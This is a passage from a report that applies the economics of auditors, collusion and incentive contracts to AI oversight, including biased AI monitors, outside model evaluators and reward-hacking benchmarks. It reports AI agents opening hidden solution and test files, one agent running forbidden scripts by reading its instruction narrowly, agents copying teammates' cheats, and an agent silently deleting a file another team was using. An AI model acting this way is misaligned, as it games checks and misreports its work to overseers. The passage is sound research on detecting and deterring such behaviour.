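Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, published 1986) gave the standard account of collusion between a supervisor and an agent. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of what the agent is hiding, which it can withhold but not invent. If the proof would cost the agent money, the agent will offer the supervisor a share of that money to keep quiet. To prevent this, the principal has to pay the supervisor more for the proof than the agent can afford to pay for silence.

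The regulator in the previous section paid a low-cost firm 85 for a job that cost the firm 80, because it could not tell this firm from a high-cost one. If a supervisor brings proof of the low cost, the regulator can pay only 80. But the firm then loses its profit of 5, so it would pay the supervisor up to 5 to hide the proof. If the regulator matches that by offering the supervisor 5 for the proof, it spends 85 in total and saves nothing.

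In this example, the supervisor is useful only if bribes are inefficient. They usually are, since the firm has to disguise the payment, both sides risk discovery, and neither can sue if the other breaks the deal. Suppose a bribe that costs the firm 5 is therefore worth only 3 to the supervisor. A reward of just over 3 then beats the bribe, and the regulator saves almost 2 each time the supervisor finds proof.

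Penalties create the same problem. In the inspection game, an agent gains 1 from a violation that nobody reports and loses 4 from one that the inspector reports, so it would pay up to 5 for silence. If the penalty rises from 4 to 9, the agent would pay up to 10, and the inspector becomes more expensive to keep honest. If a bribe of 2 is enough, an agent that violates and pays it ends up only 1 worse off than if it had complied, so the overseer must inspect 50% of jobs instead of 20% to deter violations.

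An agent can also pay the supervisor not to look. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added this kind of deal to Tirole's model and found that the principal can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. That condition may fail for complicated AI work, such as the six-day research projects that took more than a hundred hours to check.

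Even without a bribe, an auditor can have a reason to mislead if clients choose their auditors, because a lenient auditor can expect more work. Suppose an auditor earns a profit of 1 a year from a client that will stay for five more years after a good report and leave after a bad one. A false good report is then worth 5. If someone else repeats one audit in five, exposure must cost at least 25 to keep the auditor honest. If the client has no say in who audits it, a false report earns the auditor nothing, and even a small penalty is enough.

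An honest, independent auditor can still be wrong. An auditor who uses the same data and methods as the agent will tend to miss what the agent misses. Paying the auditor for accuracy doesn't help unless somebody has a better measurement to compare the report with. Shared errors are a particular danger when one AI system checks another, because both may have been trained on the same data or even be copies of one model.

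### Polluters that hired their own auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who measured air and water pollution on three visits and sent a report to the plant and to the state's pollution board. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. Some auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

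Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, for two years. At these plants:

- The researchers assigned the auditors at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
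- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of the other plants without warning the auditors there. The table shows roughly what share of readings fell within the legal limits.

| Plants | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
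|---|---|---|
| Hired their own auditors | 85% | 56% |
| Had auditors assigned to them | 67% | 62% |

Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the limit. For particles from boiler chimneys, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned them, so the reform did not work merely by attracting more honest firms.

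Pollution was also lower at the plants with assigned auditors, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits, mainly because the dirtiest plants had cut their water pollution. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The board's penalties could explain this pattern. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when a reading exceeded ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore risked little by letting its auditor report honestly. The size of the average reduction is less certain, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

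The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to how they are chosen, paid and checked. It is weaker evidence about bribery, because nobody observed whether plants paid bribes. It also tested the four changes together. Reported pollution at the plants with assigned auditors jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomized its timing. The changes probably depend on one another. An auditor who received a higher fee could keep the extra money and still not measure anything if nobody repeated the readings. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients, even with repeat readings.

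Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that the results might weaken over time if the engineers who repeat the readings began to collude with the auditors. The overseer would then need someone to check the engineers.

### What the pollution board already knew

The same researchers also tested more frequent inspections by the board itself, in an experiment with 960 plants, including the 473 in the audit study (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). The board received extra inspection teams for a random half of the plants, and a lottery decided which of those the teams visited each day. Inspections per plant rose from 1.4 to 3.2 a year. The board found about twice as many plants over the limit and more than doubled its citations. Yet average pollution did not fall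 significantly, and the share of readings within the limits rose by less than four percentage points.

The extra inspections had mostly found minor offenders. In the first year, the board recorded readings above five times the limit at 35 plants in the group with extra inspections and at 33 in the other group. The board apparently already knew where most of the worst polluters were. In the published version, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) fitted a model to the experiment and estimated that inspections of plants the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. The board inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten visits. Its information was still poor, and the model implies that better monitoring would have reduced emissions.

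In the simple inspection game every agent is alike, so the inspector loses nothing by choosing whom to inspect at random. If some agents do far more harm than others and the inspector has some idea which, choosing at random wastes many visits. The lottery in the audit study decided which auditor went to a plant, not which plants needed an audit. So an overseer can let inspectors choose where to look and still give agents no say in who inspects them.

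A corrupt inspector with discretion over whom to inspect could take bribes to stay away. But if the board had been avoiding the worst polluters, random visits should have uncovered more of them, and they didn't.

Assigning auditors reduced pollution at plants without extra inspections (the plants behind the figure of 0.21), but extra inspections offset this effect. It is hard to explain why, but perhaps the board learned nothing from the audits that its inspectors had not already found. If so, an honest auditor is most useful to an overseer with few other sources of information.

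### Credit ratings and banks' own risk models

Companies that borrow by selling bonds usually pay the agencies that rate those bonds. Investors use the rating to judge how likely the company is to repay, and many financial regulations also rely on it. An agency that rates strictly may lose the company's next bond to a rival.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how conflicts of interest affect credit ratings. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, when borrowers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the agency that borrowers paid seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared how two teams at a single agency rated CDOs, which are securities backed by bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the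 difference between the teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Neither study could assign business at random as the Gujarat experiment did, so other differences between the agencies or teams may partly explain the results.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with rating agencies that required borrowers to pay them upfront. This gives an agency less reason to inflate a borrower's rating to collect its fee, but the agency still hopes to be hired to rate that borrower's next bond.

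Large banks went further and supplied the risk estimates that determined their own capital requirements. Under the international rules known as Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could use its own models to estimate the chance that a borrower would default within a year. A lower estimate let the bank fund less of the loan with capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Supervisors first had to approve the models, one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank could have some loans whose estimates affected its capital requirement and others whose estimates did not.

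In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used this overlap to compare estimates for the same company in the same year. Estimates that affected a bank's capital requirement were 22% to 29% lower than estimates that didn't. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that the estimates banks used for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. If the requirements had been based on actual default rates, banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, 76% more than they were required to hold.

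Although the financial crisis took many lenders by surprise, it is much more plausible that the banks understated risk deliberately, or at least in a way that suited them, than that they shared an honest mistake. The same banks' estimates were not biased this way where capital did not depend on them. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, so they seem to have known about the risk. Banks that were shorter of capital also gave lower estimates, even for the same company in the same year.

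Supervisors would have found the understatement hard to catch. Banks did not significantly lower their estimates for existing borrowers when the new rules began to apply to them, so a supervisor looking for a sudden change in old estimates would have found little. The understatement was worse for loans made after the reform, and also where the rules let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves. Behn and colleagues argue that a sophisticated rule can do worse than a crude one if misconduct is hard to detect.

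A developer is in much the same position as these banks when it designs the tests for its own model and uses the results to decide whether the model is safe to release. Outside approval of the test method may not be enough, because supervisors had approved the banks' models too.

### Who hires the outside evaluators of AI

Some developers have outsiders test their models before release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, OpenAI named the American and British government institutes and three private evaluators, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It had given outside assessors early access to its o3 model. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes such testing as "an additional layer of validation for key risks". Another company that answered the survey had also used outside organizations but preferred not to name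 them.

In these arrangements, the developer chooses the evaluator, grants it access, and sets many of the terms. In November 2025 OpenAI explained the confidentiality and publication terms it uses with outside testers. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, a marketing company, OpenAI pays the testers with money or subsidized computing and never ties payment to whether the results are favorable. OpenAI also reviews drafts, and says it does so only to keep out proprietary or risky information.

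Paying an evaluator the same amount whatever it finds removes an obvious reason to flatter the developer. But the evaluator still depends on the developer for future work, and if it embarrasses the developer, its access to the next model may be delayed or denied. A government institute doesn't need the developer's money, but under a voluntary arrangement it still needs access. There is no evidence here that evaluators slant their reports. The Gujarat study is a reason to check, because the size of the problem there became clear only when someone repeated the readings.

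The comparison is limited because Gujarat had dozens of little-known audit firms, while only a few well-known groups test leading AI models. A reputation for accuracy may therefore be worth more to the AI testers. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about markets with few auditors, but add that in the United States, reports in such markets have not stayed reliable without regulatory oversight.

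Evaluators may also share the developer's errors. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes assessments in which outsiders test a model with their own methods from those in which they add to the developer's capacity. Outsiders who choose their own methods are more likely to find a fault in the developer's. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends ways to design outside evaluations and is meant to inform new standards. Common standards make results easier to compare, but they can also lead many evaluators to make the same mistake.

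Developers have some good reasons to control outside tests. OpenAI reported that Irregular, one of its testing partners, had intended to isolate a set of hacking tests, but a configuration error gave the models internet access. OpenAI then outlined changes to make such testing safer. Requiring secure conditions is sensible, but the company that sets them is also the one whose model is being tested.

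Developers could adopt most of the Gujarat reform and still insist on security. They could pay into a common fund, let an independent body draw each evaluator from a list of approved laboratories, and have a second laboratory repeat a random fifth of the tests. Comparing the results would show how much evaluators disagree, but not whether they miss the same problems.

### A monitor with a bias of its own

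An AI monitor doesn't need clients, but its goals may still differ from the developer's. Bergemann and colleagues, whose model of sandbagging appeared in the previous section, also study this problem.

The set-up is the same as for sandbagging, except that the AI system can take any action and a weaker monitor oversees it. Think of the action as setting a dial, with the right setting somewhere between 0 and 1. The system again wants the dial too high by its bias, *b*. The monitor can see *b* but not the right setting, and it wants the dial too high by *w*. The developer can give the monitor one of three powers:

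- **Approval.** The monitor either lets the system act freely or fixes the dial at 0.5.
- **Permissions.** The monitor chooses which settings the system may use.
- **Reward design.** The monitor chooses how much extra reward each setting earns.

In a numerical example, the monitor's bias is 0.1 and the system's is either 0 or 0.3. The paper's formulas give these average losses for the developer.

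| Monitor's power | Loss if system is unbiased, in thousandths | Loss if system's bias is 0.3, in thousandths |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0 | 90 |
| Permissions | 3 | 63 |
| Reward design | 10 | 10 |

With approval, the monitor lets both systems act. The developer would rather fix the dial for the biased system, because that would lose only 83, but the monitor is biased in the same direction as the system and so objects less to its bias. With permissions, the monitor stops the unbiased system from setting the dial below 0.2 and the biased one from setting it above 0.9. With reward design, the monitor chooses a reward that rises or falls linearly along the dial. This replaces the system's bias with the monitor's, so the dial is always 0.1 too high.

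More power lets the monitor use its information better but also impose more of its bias. The developer should choose approval if fewer than about 9% of systems are biased, permissions if between 9% and 12% are, and reward design if more than 12% are. A more biased monitor should generally have less power over rewards.

### Tempting the system with extreme actions

The developer can do better still by writing a menu of rewards and limiting the monitor to picking from it. The monitor reports the system's bias, and the matching reward exactly cancels the reported bias. If the report is accurate, the system chooses the right setting every time.

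A monitor that wants the dial too high has a reason to understate the system's bias, so that some of it remains. The menu prevents this by including two settings far outside the normal range, for example 1.8 and −0.8. The rewards for these settings are just low enough that a system with no remaining bias has no reason to choose them. If the monitor understates the bias, the system still leans upward and chooses 1.8 whenever its preferred setting is above 1. If the monitor overstates the bias, the system sometimes chooses −0.8.

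Suppose again that the system's bias is 0.3 and the monitor's is 0.1. The monitor reports 0.3, because then the dial is always right and the monitor's loss is 0.01. If it reported 0.2, the dial would be at the monitor's preferred setting nine times in ten, but the system would choose 1.8 the rest of the time, and the monitor's average loss would rise to 0.056.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that such a menu gives the developer the ideal outcome even if the developer knows only an upper limit on the monitor's bias. With extreme settings of 1.8 and −0.8, the menu works for any monitor bias up to nearly 0.178 in either direction. As in Tirole's model, a false report leaves the supervisor worse off. But here the loss comes from the system's bad behavior, which also harms the developer.

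The proof assumes that the monitor reads the system's bias perfectly. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, drops that assumption. Suppose the system's bias can be anything within some range, and the monitor faithfully reports what it reads, but its reading is 0.05 too low. In 95% of cases, the system sets the dial 0.05 too high, which adds 0.95 × 0.05², or about 0.002, to the average loss. In the other 5%, it sets the dial to 1.8 when the right setting is between 0.95 and 1. The average squared error in those cases is about 0.68, which adds 0.05 × 0.68, or 0.034. The expected loss is therefore about 0.036, and it is the same if the reading is 0.05 too high.

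If the same monitor instead sets a plain linear reward, with no extreme settings, the dial is off by the sum of the monitor's bias and its misreading. When readings are equally likely to be too high or too low, the expected loss is *w*² + 0.05². Even at the largest bias the menu can handle, the expected loss is only 0.034.

| Size of misreading | Menu, loss in thousandths | Linear reward, monitor bias 0.1 | Linear reward, monitor bias 0.178 |
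|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 10.0 | 31.6 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 31.7 |
| 0.05 | 36.4 | 12.5 | 34.1 |

A misreading of 0.05 is thus enough to make the linear reward better than the menu for every monitor the menu was meant to handle. The loss from the menu grows roughly in proportion to the misreading, while the loss from the linear reward increases only by the square of the misreading. If the monitor always errs in the direction of its own bias, the linear reward is better only when that bias is below about 0.14.

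The monitor may also misreport if it knows that its readings can be wrong. Suppose its bias is 0.1 and its readings are equally likely to be 0.05 too high or too low. It then does best to report 0.05 less than it reads, which raises the developer's loss from 0.036 to about 0.041.

The assumption that the monitor reads bias perfectly is therefore critical for the menu, but much less important for approval. In the example with system biases of 0 and 0.3, an approving monitor that misread them by 0.05 would make the same decisions. Before using a menu with extreme actions, a developer would need to know how accurately its monitor reads bias. It could find out by training test systems to have biases it has chosen, much as the experimenters who tested the spectrum auctions assigned the bidders' values.

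## Tasks and actions the contract leaves out

Even an honest and accurate auditor checks only what the overseer has asked it to check. The overseer may know when it writes the contract that it cares about something it can't measure well, such as whether code will be easy to maintain. It may also fail to think of something, as when a robot knocks over a vase because its designers never considered vases. Economists have a well-developed theory of tasks that are hard to measure, but their theory of unforeseen actions is much less developed.

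### Ten hours and two tasks

Suppose an agent will work ten hours on a job for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how it divides the time. It spends *m* hours on a task the principal can measure, such as writing code that passes tests, and *u* hours on one the principal can't, such as keeping the code readable. The job is worth *m* × *u* to the principal, so neither task is worth anything without the other. The principal asks for five hours of each. The agent has no reason to refuse, so the job is worth 5 × 5 = 25.

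Now the principal adds a bonus for each measured hour. Even with a one-cent bonus, the agent earns most by spending all ten hours on the measured task, which makes the job worth nothing to the principal. A bigger bonus may persuade the agent to work longer, but the extra hours also go to the measured task. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though the measured task is valuable and the measurement is perfect.

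Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, proved this for jobs in which the unmeasured task is essential. They wanted to explain why so many contracts pay a fixed wage when earlier theory implied that pay should depend on results. The usual answer was that performance pay makes a worker's income risky, but their result holds even if the worker doesn't mind risk. One of their examples is home remodeling. Contracts seldom reward finishing on time, though delays are common and disruptive, because a builder in a hurry could neglect things that are hard to put in a contract, such as attention to detail. Contracts for commercial buildings often do reward it, and commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality better.

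The critical assumption is that the two tasks are equally tiring, so the agent cares only about total hours. To relax it, suppose the agent spends 5 + *x* hours on the measured task and 5 + *y* hours on the unmeasured one, where *x* and *y* can be negative, at a cost of ½*x*² + ½*y*² + *sxy*. When *s* is 1, the cost depends only on total hours, as before, and when *s* is 0, the agent tires of each task separately. The table shows the bonus that gives the highest value after subtracting the agent's cost, which the principal must cover in wages.

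| *s* | Best bonus per measured hour | Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 37.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 4.3 | 26.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 25.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

So the advice to keep incentives weak applies only when the tasks compete for the agent's effort. Mistakes about whether they compete are also not equally harmful. If *s* is 0.5 and the principal pays a bonus of 5 because it wrongly believes the tasks are separate, value minus cost is 2.8, compared with 25 with no bonus.

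The advice also requires an agent that does some work without a bonus, as Holmstrom and Milgrom point out. An agent that does nothing without a bonus will do nothing for a fixed wage. An AI system that learns only from rewards is close to that case, but a language model is not, because it learns from human text before it receives any reward and will attempt most tasks anyway.

Besides weakening the bonus, a principal can split the job, giving the measurable tasks to one agent with strong incentives and the rest to another with a fixed wage. It can also forbid activities that would draw the agent away from the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat such bans as a substitute for rewards and expect the most bans where performance is hardest to measure.

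### Chilean audits and executive pay

Chilean procurement law encourages public bodies to buy through auctions, in which suppliers compete, rather than direct contracts, in which officials pick the supplier. But auctions have more rules, and the national comptroller's auditors ran more than twice as many checks on an auction as on a direct contract. An official who wanted a clean audit therefore had a reason to avoid auctions.

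The economists Maria Paula Gerardino, Stephan Litschig and Dina Pomeranz tested whether audits push officials toward ways of buying that auditors check less. The comptroller had used a risk score to choose whom to audit, so public bodies just above a cutoff were more likely to face an audit than very similar bodies just below it. The audits led officials to hold fewer auctions and sign more direct contracts, which the comptroller checked less thoroughly. This is good causal evidence that people move toward whatever the auditor examines less, at least for bodies near the cutoff. The comptroller already knew about both methods of buying, so it could remove much of the distortion by checking direct contracts as thoroughly as auctions.

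Companies face a similar problem when they pay executives according to earnings or the share price. In a 2005 study, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed more than 400 financial executives. About 80% said they would cut spending in areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project, even if the delay slightly reduced the company's value.

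Executives can also change the accounts instead of the business. In 2006 Daniel Bergstresser and Thomas Philippon reported that companies made more use of discretionary accounting adjustments when the chief executive's pay depended more on the share price. But such companies also differ in other ways. In 2010 Christopher Armstrong, Alan Jagolinzer and David Larcker matched companies on many characteristics and found no sign that stronger share incentives led to more accounting irregularities and, if anything, found fewer irregularities where those incentives were stronger.

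Evidence from executive pay supports the multitask model more firmly on neglected investment than on manipulated accounts. Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen used the dates when executives become free to sell shares, which companies usually set years ahead. They found that spending on research and equipment grew more slowly in years when a chief executive could sell more shares.

### Paying a share when the agent's options are unknown

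In all these cases the principal could have named the neglected task. In 2015 Gabriel Carroll asked what a principal should pay when it knows only some of the agent's possible actions and judges each contract by the worst result the contract allows.

Suppose the principal knows one way to do a job. This method costs the agent 25 and produces 80 or 120 with equal probability, so 100 on average. The agent may have any number of other methods. Output cannot fall below zero, and the agent cannot pay the principal.

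If the agent gets half the output, the known method earns it 50 − 25 = 25. The agent will use another method only if that earns it at least 25. Since its pay is half the output, such a method must produce at least 50 on average, so the principal is sure to keep at least 25 on average without knowing anything about the other methods.

A bonus for reaching a target gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the agent gets 45 whenever output is at least 80, so the known method earns it 20. The agent would earn just as much from a method that costs nothing and produces exactly 80 four times out of nine and nothing otherwise. The principal would then keep 35 four times out of nine, or about 15.6 on average. No other combination of target and bonus guarantees the principal more than about 15.6.

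Carroll's proof shows how to improve on any such contract. A straight line from zero through the point where output is 80 and pay is 45 gives the agent 56.25% of output, which is never less than the bonus would have paid. The known method now earns the agent 31.25 after its cost, so any method the agent prefers must earn at least that much. Because the agent's share is the same at every level of output, that method must produce at least 55.6 on average, which leaves the principal at least 24.3. Carroll proved that for every contract there is a straight line that guarantees the principal at least as much. With a single known method, the agent's best share is the square root of the ratio of the method's cost to its average output, which here is √(25/100), or one half.

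The theorem assumes a very cautious principal. One that considers strange methods unlikely may reasonably prefer a different contract with a better average result.

### When one option can do severe harm

The assumption that output can't fall below zero is critical for AI oversight. Suppose that some unlisted method could cost the principal 1,000, and that the agent still can't pay damages. With a half share of any positive output, the agent might choose a method that produces 120 five times in twelve and a loss of 1,000 otherwise. It earns 25 on average, the same as with the known method, while the principal loses about 558. The agent could choose this method without wanting to do harm, as long as it is indifferent to losses it doesn't share.

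One fix is to measure the agent's share from the worst possible outcome instead of from zero, so that the agent's pay falls as the damage grows. Carroll's theorem then applies again, with all output measured from that point. If the worst possible loss is *D*, the best guarantee in the example is 125 − 10√(100 + *D*). This is 25 when *D* is zero, as before, but it falls to zero when *D* is about 56 and to a loss of 207 when *D* is 1,000. So if an agent could do damage worth more than about half of what the job normally produces, no payment scheme can guarantee that the principal avoids a loss, and a principal this cautious would not delegate the job.

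UK AISI asks what a principal should do when severe harm is possible. Judging by the formula, one place to start is capping the worst loss. A cap of 20 would restore a guarantee of about 15, and an overseer can often cap losses without listing the actions that would cause them. For example, backups limit the damage from any deletion, and a spending limit limits losses from purchases that nobody foresaw.

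### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq had to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors regularly checked that none was missing. As late as November 1990 they found Iraq's declared reactor fuel in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large undeclared program to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, where inspectors had been checking the declared fuel. Iraq's main method used giant electromagnets, a technique the United States had abandoned in the 1940s and that few experts expected anyone to revive.

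The agency knew that a country might hide material, and its rules allowed special inspections, so it was not completely unaware. But its routine work began from what countries declared, and visiting the declared fuel more often would not have revealed the magnets.

In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must declare much more, including related research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and must let inspectors visit places with no declared material. Inspectors can also take dust samples, which may reveal uranium enrichment by any method. South Korea brought the protocol into force in 2004 and that year disclosed that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 without declaring it. But the protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

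### Whether economists can model unawareness

Carroll's principal knows that it doesn't know the agent's options. A principal may also be unaware that there is anything to guard against. In one of the few models of this kind that Carlier and Davidson found, an employer doesn't realize that a worker can improve short-run results in ways that worsen later ones. The worker does so, and the employer is worse off.

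The economists whom Carlier and Davidson consulted thought that such models don't teach much, because their conclusions follow almost directly from their assumptions. The modeler chooses the harmful action and assumes that the principal has overlooked it. People disagree about whether AI designers will overlook such an action, and the model assumes that they will. Hanson replied that the conclusions of supply and demand also follow quite directly from its assumptions, and that a model should be judged by whether it is useful, not by whether it is simple.

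Hanson is right that a model's simplicity is not an objection to it. But supply and demand is useful partly because economists can estimate both curves from past prices and sales, and nobody can estimate how often designers will overlook something that has never happened. Carroll's theorem is a better reply to the consulted economists than Hanson's example. The principal in it expects the agent to have unlisted actions, so the theorem can address them and yield advice that nobody could have seen just by reading the assumptions.

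### Reward hacking and the two models

Reward hacking can involve both problems. A model that writes code to pass visible tests may neglect quality that the tests don't measure, and it may also find a loophole that the designers never noticed, such as a way to read the answers. Such a loophole breaks another condition of Carroll's proof, that the principal sees the true output. If an unlisted action makes an output of zero look like 100, an agent with a half share collects 50, and the principal loses 50 instead of making the guaranteed gain of 25.

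Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested whether it matters that the designer can name the forbidden action. They took 89 programming tasks and put a folder containing the solution and the grading tests where the agent could find it. Software recorded every time an agent opened those files. The researchers then varied one instruction. The table gives the share of runs in which each model opened the files.

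| Model | No instruction | General warning not to exploit vulnerabilities | Told not to open solution or test files | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

For four of the five models, a general warning roughly halved the rate, and a warning that named the action cut it to nearly zero. Roth and colleagues regard the general warning as the most realistic condition, since designers usually don't know which loopholes exist. A general warning had much less effect in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. There, a prompt that stressed valid methods lowered the cheating rate by only about 6 percentage points, from a base above 50%.

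Even a precise ban leaves gaps. In one run, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents. It ran the scripts in the folder instead, reasoning that the instruction didn't forbid running them. The results in the table's first column deserve a somewhat more charitable reading, because the agents' instructions didn't mention the files, although a note inside the folder was meant to keep them out. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the solution and offered to redo the work without it.

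An agent may also be unaware of some of its own options, which neither economic model allows for. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which more than 20,000 agents could see their teammates' submissions. Nearly all agents that saw a cheat labeled "accepted" copied it, and most still did when the same cheat was labeled "rejected". The label mattered, as an incentive model implies, but much of the effect seems to have come from seeing the cheat at all. On a new problem with no submissions to copy, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. An overseer that lets agents see which cheats it has caught may therefore be teaching them how to cheat.

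### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the widest recent comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Much like the robot with the vase, it achieved the measured goal but neglected one that the instructions didn't state.

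| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. With so few scenarios, the estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of the best models is therefore uncertain, but the gap between them and the worst is too large to be due to chance. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

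The UK institute, AISI, found higher cheating rates for some earlier models on hacking tasks with explicit rules. All five models it tested tried to cheat, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). AISI used an AI monitor to find the attempts and treats the results as lower bounds. When its researchers asked the models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

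### What the rates reveal about incentives

A cheating rate depends heavily on the opportunities a test provides, so none of the rates below should be read as a model's general tendency to cheat. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found that most runs on one task were flagged for cheating, while no agent cheated on a set of competition mathematics problems. Roth and colleagues ran four of their five models on two other benchmarks. All four cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in one and at most 2% in the other. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often in Roth and colleagues' own test and least often in the benchmark with the high rates. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tie in Gray Swan's table, but Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2 on a benchmark peralice helped build.

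Trends over time are just as hard to interpret. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that violations generally rose from one model release to the next on five sets of tasks, until the releases of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. AISI saw no clear relation between cheating and capability, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. The drop from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 in Gray Swan's table fits that conclusion but doesn't show which change in training was responsible. For example, the developer may have repaired faulty tasks or penalized the cheating it caught, which can also favor cheating that is harder to see.

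None of these comparisons varies the strength of the reward, which is the multitask model's main concern. Nobody rewards a model during such a test, so its behavior reflects incentives from its earlier training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a closer comparison, between two related models. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while a version trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, did so in 13.9%. The multitask model would predict this increase if the rewards omitted something important, but this is only one pair of models on one benchmark.

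An older experiment, run by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI in 2022, varied the amount of training directly. They trained language models to score well on an imperfect imitation of a scoring system. As training continued, the models' score on the original system rose and then fell, so stopping early was best. This is the closest parallel in AI to the advice that weak incentives can be best. Many developers already weaken incentives in a similar way by penalizing a model for drifting too far from its starting point.

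A direct test of the multitask model would train copies of one AI model on the same tasks but vary the reward for passing the visible tests, then have people grade the qualities that the tests miss. If the multitask model is right, those qualities should get worse as the reward grows, especially where they compete with test-passing for the AI's effort. To study unlisted actions, researchers could plant several loopholes in the tasks and penalize the use of only some. If the AI switches to the others, penalizing known loopholes gives little protection against those that nobody has found.

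## Whether debate between opponents brings out the truth

An overseer that cannot list every loophole in advance can reward a rival AI system for finding them, as in debate. Economists had long studied similar contests between sellers, lobbyists or lawyers who know more than the people they are trying to persuade.

### Evidence that the judge can check

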